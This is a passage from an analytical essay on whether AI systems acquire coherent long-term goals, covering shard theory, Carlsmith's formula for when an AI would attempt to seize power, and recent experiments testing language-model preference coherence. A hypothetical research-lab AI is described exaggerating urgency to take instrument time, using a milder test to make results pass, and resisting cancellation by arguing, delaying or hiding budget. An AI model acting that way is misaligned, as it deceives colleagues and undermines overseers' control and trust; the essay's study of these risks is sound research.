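A single network could also have many aims that don't combine into a single goal. In 2022 Turner and the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed "shard theory", which extends Turner's view of reward. It holds that reward strengthens many separate pieces of decision-making, called shards, each active mainly in situations like those where it was rewarded. A warehouse robot might have one shard that moves it towards parcels when it sees them, another that slows it down near people, and another that sends it to the charger when its battery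 is low. The robot's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. The parcel shard could be very strong in a loading bay and have no influence in a meeting about the building's lifts.

One objection is that shards with long-term aims will gradually take over, because a shard that influences plans for next year can preserve its own influence in a way that a shard reacting only to what is in front of the robot can't. The robot would then act as if it had one long-term aim, or a fixed compromise between a few. But this assumes that the shards have the most influence on how the robot develops. If the robot keeps learning from its work, and is rewarded for quick and careful deliveries, training will keep strengthening the short-term shards. People who work with the robot may also distrust long-term schemes and retrain it when they notice one.

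Discussions of AI risk often describe a system with one final goal that determines when it uses each of its skills and never changes because of anything it learns. In a 2022 post titled "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", the writer known as nostalgebraist called such a system a wrapper-mind and saw no reason why high intelligence should require this structure. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) People don't seem to be wrapper-minds. A doctor may pursue one aim in surgery and another at chess, and may later decide that neither matters as much as she had thought. The stronger "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent.

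Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals suggests that a wrapper-mind would stay one, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist because it gives no reason to think training would produce one. A more worrying possibility is that a system with many conflicting drives creates a wrapper-mind on purpose. It might not know what it ultimately wants but realise that power would help with nearly all of it. It could then build a successor whose only goal is to gain power on its behalf, and put off the other questions. To do this, a system would already have to think far ahead about its own future, and many shards wouldn't give it any reason to.

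### Safety without long-term aims

Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AI systems will end up with strange aims and that a superintelligence with strange aims would ruin the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, answers that this would be a problem mainly for systems with long-term aims that they pursue to the extreme. He accepts that almost any such aim would lead to disaster unless it was exactly right. But he doesn't think that people should be trying to build such systems. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, and this doesn't require it to share human hopes for the distant future. (He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, which develops such systems.)

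Carlsmith considers four things that affect whether an AI would try to seize power: how satisfied it is with the best acceptable option, how much it objects to the methods it would have to use, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. One can put these in a rough formula. The AI makes the attempt if

p · V + (1 − p) · L − I > S.

Here p is its chance of success, V is what success is worth to it, L is what failure is worth, I is its aversion to the methods, and S is the value of the best acceptable option. Take S = 8 and L = 0:

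| Value of success (V) | Aversion to the methods (I) | The AI makes the attempt if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3 | never |
| 100 | 3 | 0.11 |

Greater capability raises a system's chance of success, and fear of failure won't restrain a system that is sure to succeed. But if the system places little value on succeeding, its aversion to the methods required can still stop it. If it has open-ended, long-term aims, it may value success so much that the same aversion makes little difference.

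Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that the AI might not have so many preferences, and that one open-ended preference needn't outweigh the rest. He thinks the book assumes that the AI will have almost nothing to lose by taking over the world. In the formula, that means p is close to 1 and I is close to zero, so any gain is enough to motivate a takeover.

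He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will deliberately give AI systems long-term aims, because customers want results that take years to achieve. But he sees little commercial demand for a system that cares about the next million years. An AI could work towards a distant result only because someone told it to, much as a kind person might work hard to save a child because kindness requires it. Other copies of the same AI would have other instructions. Many useful jobs, such as checking other systems for suspicious behaviour, involve no long-term aim.

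The motives Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions, not to their results. An AI with such a motive against lying would refuse to lie today even if it could foresee that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. A system that minimised its total number of lies would tell the one today. One could describe the first AI as having a utility function that changes every day and penalises only lies told that day. Carlsmith points out that time doesn't appear in the coherence theorems, so they don't rule this out.

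Carlsmith discusses several difficulties with his proposal. An AI that has to earn money without lying may find another harmful method that doesn't quite count as a lie, and blocking that one may lead it to the next. If the motive against lying is too weak, a large enough gain will override it, but if it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false. An AI that never lies could also build another AI that does.

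He thinks relying on such motives in systems more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous, and hopes people would have to do it only briefly. His argument is strongest for systems of intermediate capability, which have few chances of seizing power and could help researchers make the next generation safer.

### When one system is strongly motivated

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Grace that an AGI won't necessarily have a fierce drive to control everything, but he didn't accept that it almost certainly won't. He pointed out that the more groups build AGI, the more likely at least one is to produce a system with such a drive. If each of twenty developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. So it may not be enough for most systems to be weakly motivated.

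Weakly motivated systems would have to protect people from any strongly motivated exception. Byrnes saw a tension between two reassuring claims. The first is that ordinary systems are safe because they don't make ruthless long-term plans. The second is that these systems will foresee a dangerous system's plans and stop it. But systems that never think about ruthless plans would be poor at foreseeing them.

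The two claims are compatible if a system can predict a plan without being motivated to carry it out. A service that searches a company's software for weaknesses must predict what an attacker would do, but its task ends with a report. In Drexler's world, very capable services would also exist before anyone built a broadly motivated agent. Defenders using those services would still be at a disadvantage, because somebody has to ask for the report, read it and repair the software, while an attacking agent can act as soon as it finds a weakness. If customers replaced slow defences with agents that respond on their own initiative, one strongly motivated system would have led people to build others.

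### A research project that takes a year

Suppose a university lab asks an AI to spend a year looking for a battery electrolyte that lasts 5,000 charging cycles. The lab gives the AI a fixed budget and access to shared instruments, and a director oversees the project.

Much of the work in a research project requires no persistent aim. One system can summarise papers, another can control a pipette, and a third can analyse measurements, without any of them having information about the project's purpose. Choosing the next experiment requires pursuing some outcome, but that outcome can be as limited as finding the test that would best distinguish between two hypotheses.

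A year-long project does need something to keep it on course. If there is a 3 per cent chance in each of 50 weeks that the work drifts to a side question and never returns, the chance that it stays on course is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. But the aim could be set out in a written plan, and if a weekly review against that plan catches nine out of ten such drifts, the chance rises to 86 per cent. The project as a whole then pursues its aim persistently, even though most of its parts keep no memory from one day to the next.

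If Gwern's argument is right, the laboratory will be tempted to drop the review. Suppose the review takes one day a week and the other work takes four, and the AI can do that other work ten times as fast. A week's progress then takes 1.4 days with the review (3.6 times as fast as before) and 0.4 days without it (12.5 times as fast). An AI that kept itself on course would therefore be worth a lot to the laboratory, which puts the laboratory under economic pressure to move the project's aim from the plan into the AI.

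The project will also need a sustained search for new methods if every electrolyte on the original list fails by March. A system of if-then rules would be stuck. A better system might search through thousands of untried compounds, and could do so by considering only chemistry. But the shortage might be of time on the shared instruments. A system that searches widely for ways around that could find that other groups give up their bookings if it exaggerates the urgency of its work, or that a milder test makes a mediocre electrolyte seem to last 5,000 cycles. Jenner and Treutlein's worry applies here, even though the AI's only goal is the project's success. Carlsmith's kind of motive could rule out both tricks, if it had enough weight and the AI didn't find a third that its makers had overlooked.

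A fixed goal might even be a disadvantage. The results in May could suggest that the electrolyte is fine and that another part of the battery is failing. A good researcher would tell the director that the project has been studying the wrong part, whereas a system that cared only about electrolytes would keep working on them. Even if the researcher's real goal was always a better battery, the AI needs only to report what it found, because the director can hold that goal and change the instructions.

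| What the project requires | Does it need persistent pursuit of an outcome? |
|---|---|
| Reading papers, running tests and analysing results | No |
| Choosing the next experiment | Only until the experiment is chosen |
| Staying on course for a year | Yes, but a plan and regular reviews can supply it |
| Finding another approach after repeated failure | Yes, though the search can stay within chemistry |
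| Getting round shortages of time, money or equipment | Yes, and here the search can reach other people |
| Resisting cancellation, or caring about the result afterwards | No |

Suppose the university cancels the project. An AI that was working on batteries because it was told to could write up its notes and stop. An AI that wanted the electrolyte for its own sake would have a reason to argue, delay or hide some of the budget. The two might have done the same work until the cancellation.

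## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function better as they grow

If greater capability makes systems more coherent, larger language models should choose more consistently than smaller ones. Researchers can test this by giving models of different sizes thousands of choices and measuring how well a single utility function fits each model's answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the fit improves as models grow. Several groups ran harder tests in 2026 and got more mixed results. All these tests use the summary reading.

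### From answers to utilities

In the usual experiment, a model reads two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and answers with the letter of the one it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 such descriptions, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution and may favour whichever option comes first. Experimenters therefore ask each question many times, in both orders. Suppose a model chooses between a horse and a kayak 100 times. It picks the horse 44 times out of 50 when the horse is option A and 25 times out of 50 when it is option B, for a total of 69. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias towards option A but also hides it. A model that always answered "A" would pick each item in every pair 50 per cent of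 the time, just like an indifferent model.

The next step is to turn frequencies into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a random utility model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the question comes up, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

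P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To find the utilities, one looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

As a small example, we can add a third outcome, receiving $10, and set every variance to ½ so that the square root is 1. Each difference in mean utility is then the z for which Φ(z) equals the observed frequency.

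| Choice | Frequency | Difference in mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Kayak over $10 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Horse over $10 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

If we set the utility of the $10 to 0, the kayak's utility is 0.99 and the horse's is 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49. The third row gives almost the same figure for the horse, so one set of utilities closely fits all three frequencies.

That need not happen. If the model had chosen the horse over the $10 only 55 per cent of the time, the third difference would be 0.13 instead of 1.48. The least-squares fit predicts frequencies of 0.52, 0.71 and 0.72, but the actual frequencies are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.55. Allowing the three variances to differ still doesn't produce an exact fit.

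The unit of this scale is the noise in the answers, whereas the traveller's scale for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam came from gambles. The two methods need not agree. If they do, a coin flip between the horse and the $10 should have a utility of about 0.745, halfway between them. If the coin flip is also as noisy as the other options, the model should choose the kayak over it about 60 per cent of the time. Testing whether a lottery's measured utility equals the average utility of its outcomes is separate from testing whether the utilities fit the choices.

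With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs, fit the utilities, and then choose more pairs whose fitted utilities are close or whose outcomes have had few comparisons. They judge the fit by how often the utilities predict the preferred outcome in comparisons they didn't use for fitting.

### What Utility Engineering found

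Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They measured capability mostly by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

More capable models were more decisive, meaning that their choice frequencies were further from 50 per cent. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness, but it is a loose measure because a model can also become more decisive by losing a bias towards answering "A". Preference cycles became rarer, occurring in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected if every answer were a coin toss. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

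In the test with lotteries, too, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as capability rose. This held both when the question gave the probabilities and when the model had to supply them itself. For example, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the utilities of particular candidates winning. When models had to supply the probabilities, the correlation between the size of the gap and the exam score was −0.68.

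The researchers also looked for signs that models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that could both lead to either a good or a bad ending. If one starting point leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, a model that values them as means should place their values 0.7 and 0.2 of the way from the value of the bad ending to that of the good one. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have relied more on what they knew about the situations than on the figures in the question.

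Models' preferences also changed with capability. More capable models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they train on overlapping text. Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes that involved coercive power over others. They were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This last result resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. However, it is a stated preference, and the researchers say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

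The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. The researchers estimated these by asking models about different numbers of the same thing, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitting a curve of the form U = a·ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A rate like this can come from a fairly mild preference if the model's utilities change little with the number of lives. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate depends on the gap between their values of b, divided by a. With a = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 is enough for a rate of ten to one, yet a model choosing between one life in each country would pick the favoured country only 68 per cent of the time.

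Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and say their results suggest "genuine internal utilities". The improving fit by itself supports the summary reading, for stated choices among these 500 outcomes. Two further findings might support the target reading. Linear probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so better in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, as Luo and colleagues showed for information about which of two actions is better. In answering the open questions, the models also only stated their choices, so different experiments are needed to test whether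 these preferences affect what models do.

Better comprehension could explain part of the trend. A small model may answer inconsistently about a rise in interest rates because it can't reliably predict the effects. A larger model that understands the sentence can answer consistently even if its preferences are no stronger. On the summary reading, this still counts as greater coherence, but it isn't evidence of stronger motivation.

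### How cycles can hide in a good fit

A high rate of correct predictions doesn't show that a single ranking produced the choices. Suppose a model compares 30 gifts two at a time, and the gifts come in ten kinds with three versions each. It always prefers a better kind to a worse one, so it prefers any flat in New York to any boat, and any boat to any pen. Within each kind, however, its preferences are circular. It prefers the red boat to the blue, the blue to the green, and the green to the red, and it gives the same answers every time.

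The 30 gifts form 435 pairs. A ranking can correctly predict all 405 choices between gifts of different kinds and two of the three choices in each of the ten cycles, for a total of 425, or 97.7 per cent. Only ten of the 4,060 possible sets of three gifts, or 0.25 per cent, form a cycle.

By both measures the language model looks almost perfectly coherent, yet each of the 30 gifts belongs to a cycle, and a trader who knew this could run a money pump with any of them. A Thurstone model would give the three boats equal utilities and predict that the language model chooses between them at random, even though its choices follow a perfectly regular pattern.

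Nobody has shown that a real model is like this. The example shows only that a model's choices between similar options can be widely inconsistent even when fewer than 1 per cent of random triples contain a cycle. To find such inconsistency, researchers have to deliberately test comparisons between similar options.

### Raising one option by degrees

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this by making one option gradually better. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one relevant property. For example, versions of "a government relaxes censorship" might range from a token change to full freedom of the press. People revised these ladders of outcomes, and another model checked them. Of the 146, 100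 passed.

The researchers then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven frequencies, which should never fall as the option improves. The strict monotonicity score is the share of these seven-point curves that never fall.

It averaged 59.5 per cent over 16 configurations of models. But when the researchers asked about two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. So the models' choices mostly ranked the versions correctly against each other, but often didn't reflect that ranking when the alternative was something else. A gap in preferences, like that of the woman with the Fabergé egg, wouldn't explain these failures, because it would make the curve flat for a stretch, apart from chance variation, but these curves go down.

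This is also a real example of inconsistent choices that can be predicted well. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model in which each step up the ladder makes the option more attractive by the same amount. Given one trial in which the language model had chosen the ladder option and one in which it had not, the fitted model gave a higher probability of choosing that option to the first trial about 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the steps, the figure fell to 66 per cent.

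Size made no consistent difference to strict monotonicity. The table gives percentages for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (writing out thoughts before answering).

| Model | Strict monotonicity, no reasoning | Strict monotonicity, reasoning | Picks better version, no reasoning | Picks better version, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 95.8 | 98.5 |
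| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 97.7 | 94.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored higher than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models a lot and those of Opus and Nemotron a little, but it lowered GLM's score by almost nine points.

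Strict monotonicity has a serious weakness as a measure of coherence because it allows ties. A model that ignored the differences between versions and always gave the same answer would score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, but its curves were notably flat. Only 58 per cent of them had a statistically significant trend, compared with an average of 77 per cent for all models. A curve that rises steadily except for a single small dip also fails the test. On average, the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in a model's frequencies, so most of the dips must have been small.

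In the last two columns of the table, by contrast, the ability to pick the better version rises with size within the GPT-5.4 family, from 95.8 to 99.0 per cent without reasoning. So the claim that "coherence does not increase with scale" holds for only some of the measures in this experiment. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. They conjecture that this training may itself make the small models more coherent.

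The failures were most common for subjects such as personal freedom and religion, where strict monotonicity without reasoning averaged 38 and 40 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

### When noise is not enough

Inconsistent answers could still come from a single ranking plus noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time. It should then choose i over k at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons:

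p(i, k) ≥ max( p(i, j), p(j, k) ).

The frequencies of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.93 for the horse, the kayak and the $10 satisfy this condition, since 0.93 is greater than 0.84. If the last frequency is 0.55 instead, they violate it by 0.84 − 0.55 = 0.29. Chawla and colleagues average these shortfalls over all triples and compare the average with what one noisy ranking could produce by chance.

The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks required judgement (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit), and two had correct answers (which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life). The models compared every pair of items in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the shortfalls were too large to be explained by noise around a single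 ranking. The violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

This result rules out less than they claim. They say that every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but that is true only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first beats the second 92 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 63 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third 74 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as each of the other two, so it fails here even though the mean utilities give a single ranking.

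Unequal noise can't explain a cycle of majorities. In Thurstone's model, x is chosen over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, and means can't form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If these frequencies are accurate, no assignment of utilities with independent noise in Thurstone's model produces them.

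Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. For example, if a model picked the ranking of one of Bales's three company directors at random for each question, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. Every answer would come from a consistent ranking, but the model's most frequent choices would form a cycle.

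In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the runaway car and the half-lives. The estimated number of rankings varied a lot. For the runaway car, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But Gemma 4 needed about three for the jokes, so a model can be consistent about one subject and not about another.

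The factual tasks show that several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Two of the rankings for DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among American cities, while the one with the most weight placed it 41st. Denver is actually 19th, so the disagreement reflects confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise that affects several items together, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer.

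### Prices and risks

Questions about money allow a stricter test, because the answers are in dollars and should be arithmetically consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one type of question, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In another, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

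Suppose a model's answer to the first question is that the customer would pay up to $300 for room X and $380 for room Y. X costs $200 and Y costs $250, so X is priced $100 below the customer's limit and Y $130 below. The model's answer to the second question should therefore be that Y could cost $30 more. If its answer is instead that Y must become $20 cheaper, a booking program would choose Y if its programmer had used the first question and X if its programmer had used the second.

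The researchers asked each question 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups for each model. For five models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups, even allowing for chance. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted four of the groups. Qwen had the largest average error for hotels, and its answers may have varied so much that the test couldn't detect some inconsistencies, so it wasn't necessarily more consistent than the other models.

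The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent.

The models in this experiment judged what someone else would pay, so the results concern their consistency as advisers more than any preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at any price. They have no human results for comparison, and people's stated prices also depend on how the question is asked.

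Models look much more coherent in a narrower task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models without reasoning to choose between investments described only by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the open-weight models, they could read the strength of each choice directly from the logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for its next word. This conversion is the same calculation as for the noisy chooser, with the logits as utilities, so the noisy-chooser description automatically fits any language model's choice on a single question, much as Shah's construction fits every policy. Buchanan and Foster point out that the real test is whether the implied utilities stay the same from one question to the next.

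They describe an investment's value as V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. In one question, option A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while option B's are 12 and 20 per cent. A chooser prefers B if β is below 1.67 and A if it is above. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees.

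The models' rankings were transitive in nearly every case, and they almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk. But moving an investment to a different position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third option worse than both others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, except when the two options were nearly equal. Near-perfect transitivity is easier to achieve here than with jokes or religious freedom, because each investment consists of two numbers and a simple rule is enough to rank them all.

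Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Training can therefore change a model's utility function, in this narrow sense, a great deal without changing its general capability.

### Inconsistent forecasts

An agent with consistent preferences can still have incoherent beliefs. The victim of Yudkowsky's Dutch book, for example, may rank prizes consistently. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested beliefs by asking 15 models for the probabilities of future movements in share prices. They asked about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of a share and a date, normally in separate conversations.

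In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either. The last figure should be the sum of the other two, 0.7833. Someone who bets at these odds on the first two events and against the third, staking a third of a dollar on each, makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that such bets can guarantee per dollar staked.

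The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to make more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But more capable models weren't always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was the most coherent, ahead of much newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Most of the remaining incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B wasn't random, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical across five repetitions. The incoherence almost vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, so the model could produce coherent probabilities when it saw the related questions together, but it was less consistent when it answered them separately. Irrelevant remarks made the incoherence worse, even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent.

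This complicates tests of preferences under uncertainty. If a model values a Democratic victory differently from the average of its values for the candidates, it may be violating expected utility, or it may have inconsistent views about who is likely to win. The same answers fit both explanations, and a model's results on implicit lotteries could improve with capability just because its forecasts do.

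### Which studies compared capability

Only some of this research addresses the effect of capability.

| Authors | What the models judged | Did they compare models by capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two outcomes they preferred | Yes. Fit, transitivity and the lottery results improved. |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better and worse versions of an outcome | Yes, by size. Strict monotonicity showed no steady rise. |
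| Andrews and Sarkar | Probabilities of events | Only by accuracy on the same forecasts. More accurate models were more coherent. |
| Chawla and colleagues | Jokes, moral dilemmas and facts | Not systematically. |
| Ford and colleagues | What a customer would pay | No. |
| Buchanan and Foster | Investments | Their main comparison is between developers. |

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites the first two studies together in arguing that coherence improves with scale and with training. The two results are compatible if, as models grow, they first become consistent about outcomes that differ a lot. Most random pairs from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts differ this much, so choosing more consistently between them improves the overall fit. Consistency between close alternatives would add little to that fit, and could improve more slowly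 or not at all.

There is still little evidence for this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues used models from early 2025 and before, while Ajayi and colleagues used mostly newer ones and a different measure. To separate the effect of size from the effects of reasoning and of copying larger models, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model the same way and run both tests on each.

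## Whether models act consistently on preferences and goals

A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. On the summary reading, a utility function fitted to a model's answers describes the model well only if it also fits its behavior elsewhere, such as how well it writes or how carefully it measures. Most of the experiments below test whether it does, and one also examines a model's internals for something closer to a target.

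### Working for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to its answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

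Each model then entered imaginary competitions in which it wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt included a sponsor's promise to fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 humans at the top of its list of species and saving one jellyfish at the bottom, so it might write one essay to save 60 humans and another on the same topic to save a jellyfish. A panel of three other language models then compared the two essays without seeing the sponsor's offer.

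The panel compared 8,400 pairs and declared a tie in 54 per cent of them. In the rest, it chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and panel:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first one won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
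| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the panel could recognise it. It also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

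Weak incentives don't seem to explain the lack of effect either. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably raise the win rate, although the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest rate, 57.3 per cent. The models' essays were no better when a thousand human lives were at stake than when nothing was. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. On a programming test, they solved 57.7 per cent of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent for a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent when no outcome was offered.

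This could show weak motivation or just a poor incentive, depending on how the models interpreted the offer. A model may not believe that anybody will save a jellyfish because of an essay. The prompts also told the models not to mention the sponsor and to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model could take as an instruction to ignore the stakes. The models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which counts against both explanations because it shows they didn't entirely ignore what the prompt said about the sponsor. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and this training could make a model write worse even if it didn't expect any real harm.

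A strongly motivated agent might also write equally well for both outcomes. If effort has no downside for the agent and it prefers saving a jellyfish to not saving one, it should do its best for the jellyfish as well as for the 60 people. By the same reasoning, it should do its best for a children's hospital. The sponsor's offer concerned a children's hospital in both versions of the effort comparison, yet the models wrote better when given a plea for more effort. So if they took the offers at face value, they weren't maximising the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman had fitted.

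The models might still be strongly motivated by other things. A translator may care a lot about doing what a client asks and not at all about how the client spends the profits. Preferences could also matter more when a model's decision leads directly to the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations matched their preferences. The effects of those preferences on the models' performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to choosing between two outcomes than writing an essay is.

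Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the concern is that a model will pursue them on its own initiative. But a model that screens job applications has to choose between people, and a ranking of nationalities could do harm there even if it never led the model to write a better essay.

### Using a capability and having it

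Poor work can come from a lack of ability or from a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities for the goal in its instructions, and they calculate it as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀]).

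E[R] is the expected return, or average score. The subscript π stands for the model's actual policy, π₀ for a policy that picks actions at random, and π\* for the best policy available with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model with limited capabilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully, whereas its failures would lower its score under maximum entropy goal-directedness.

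In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If the model measures an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block once each, the shorter one will seem taller about 20 per cent of the time. With four measurements of each, this falls to about 5 per cent.

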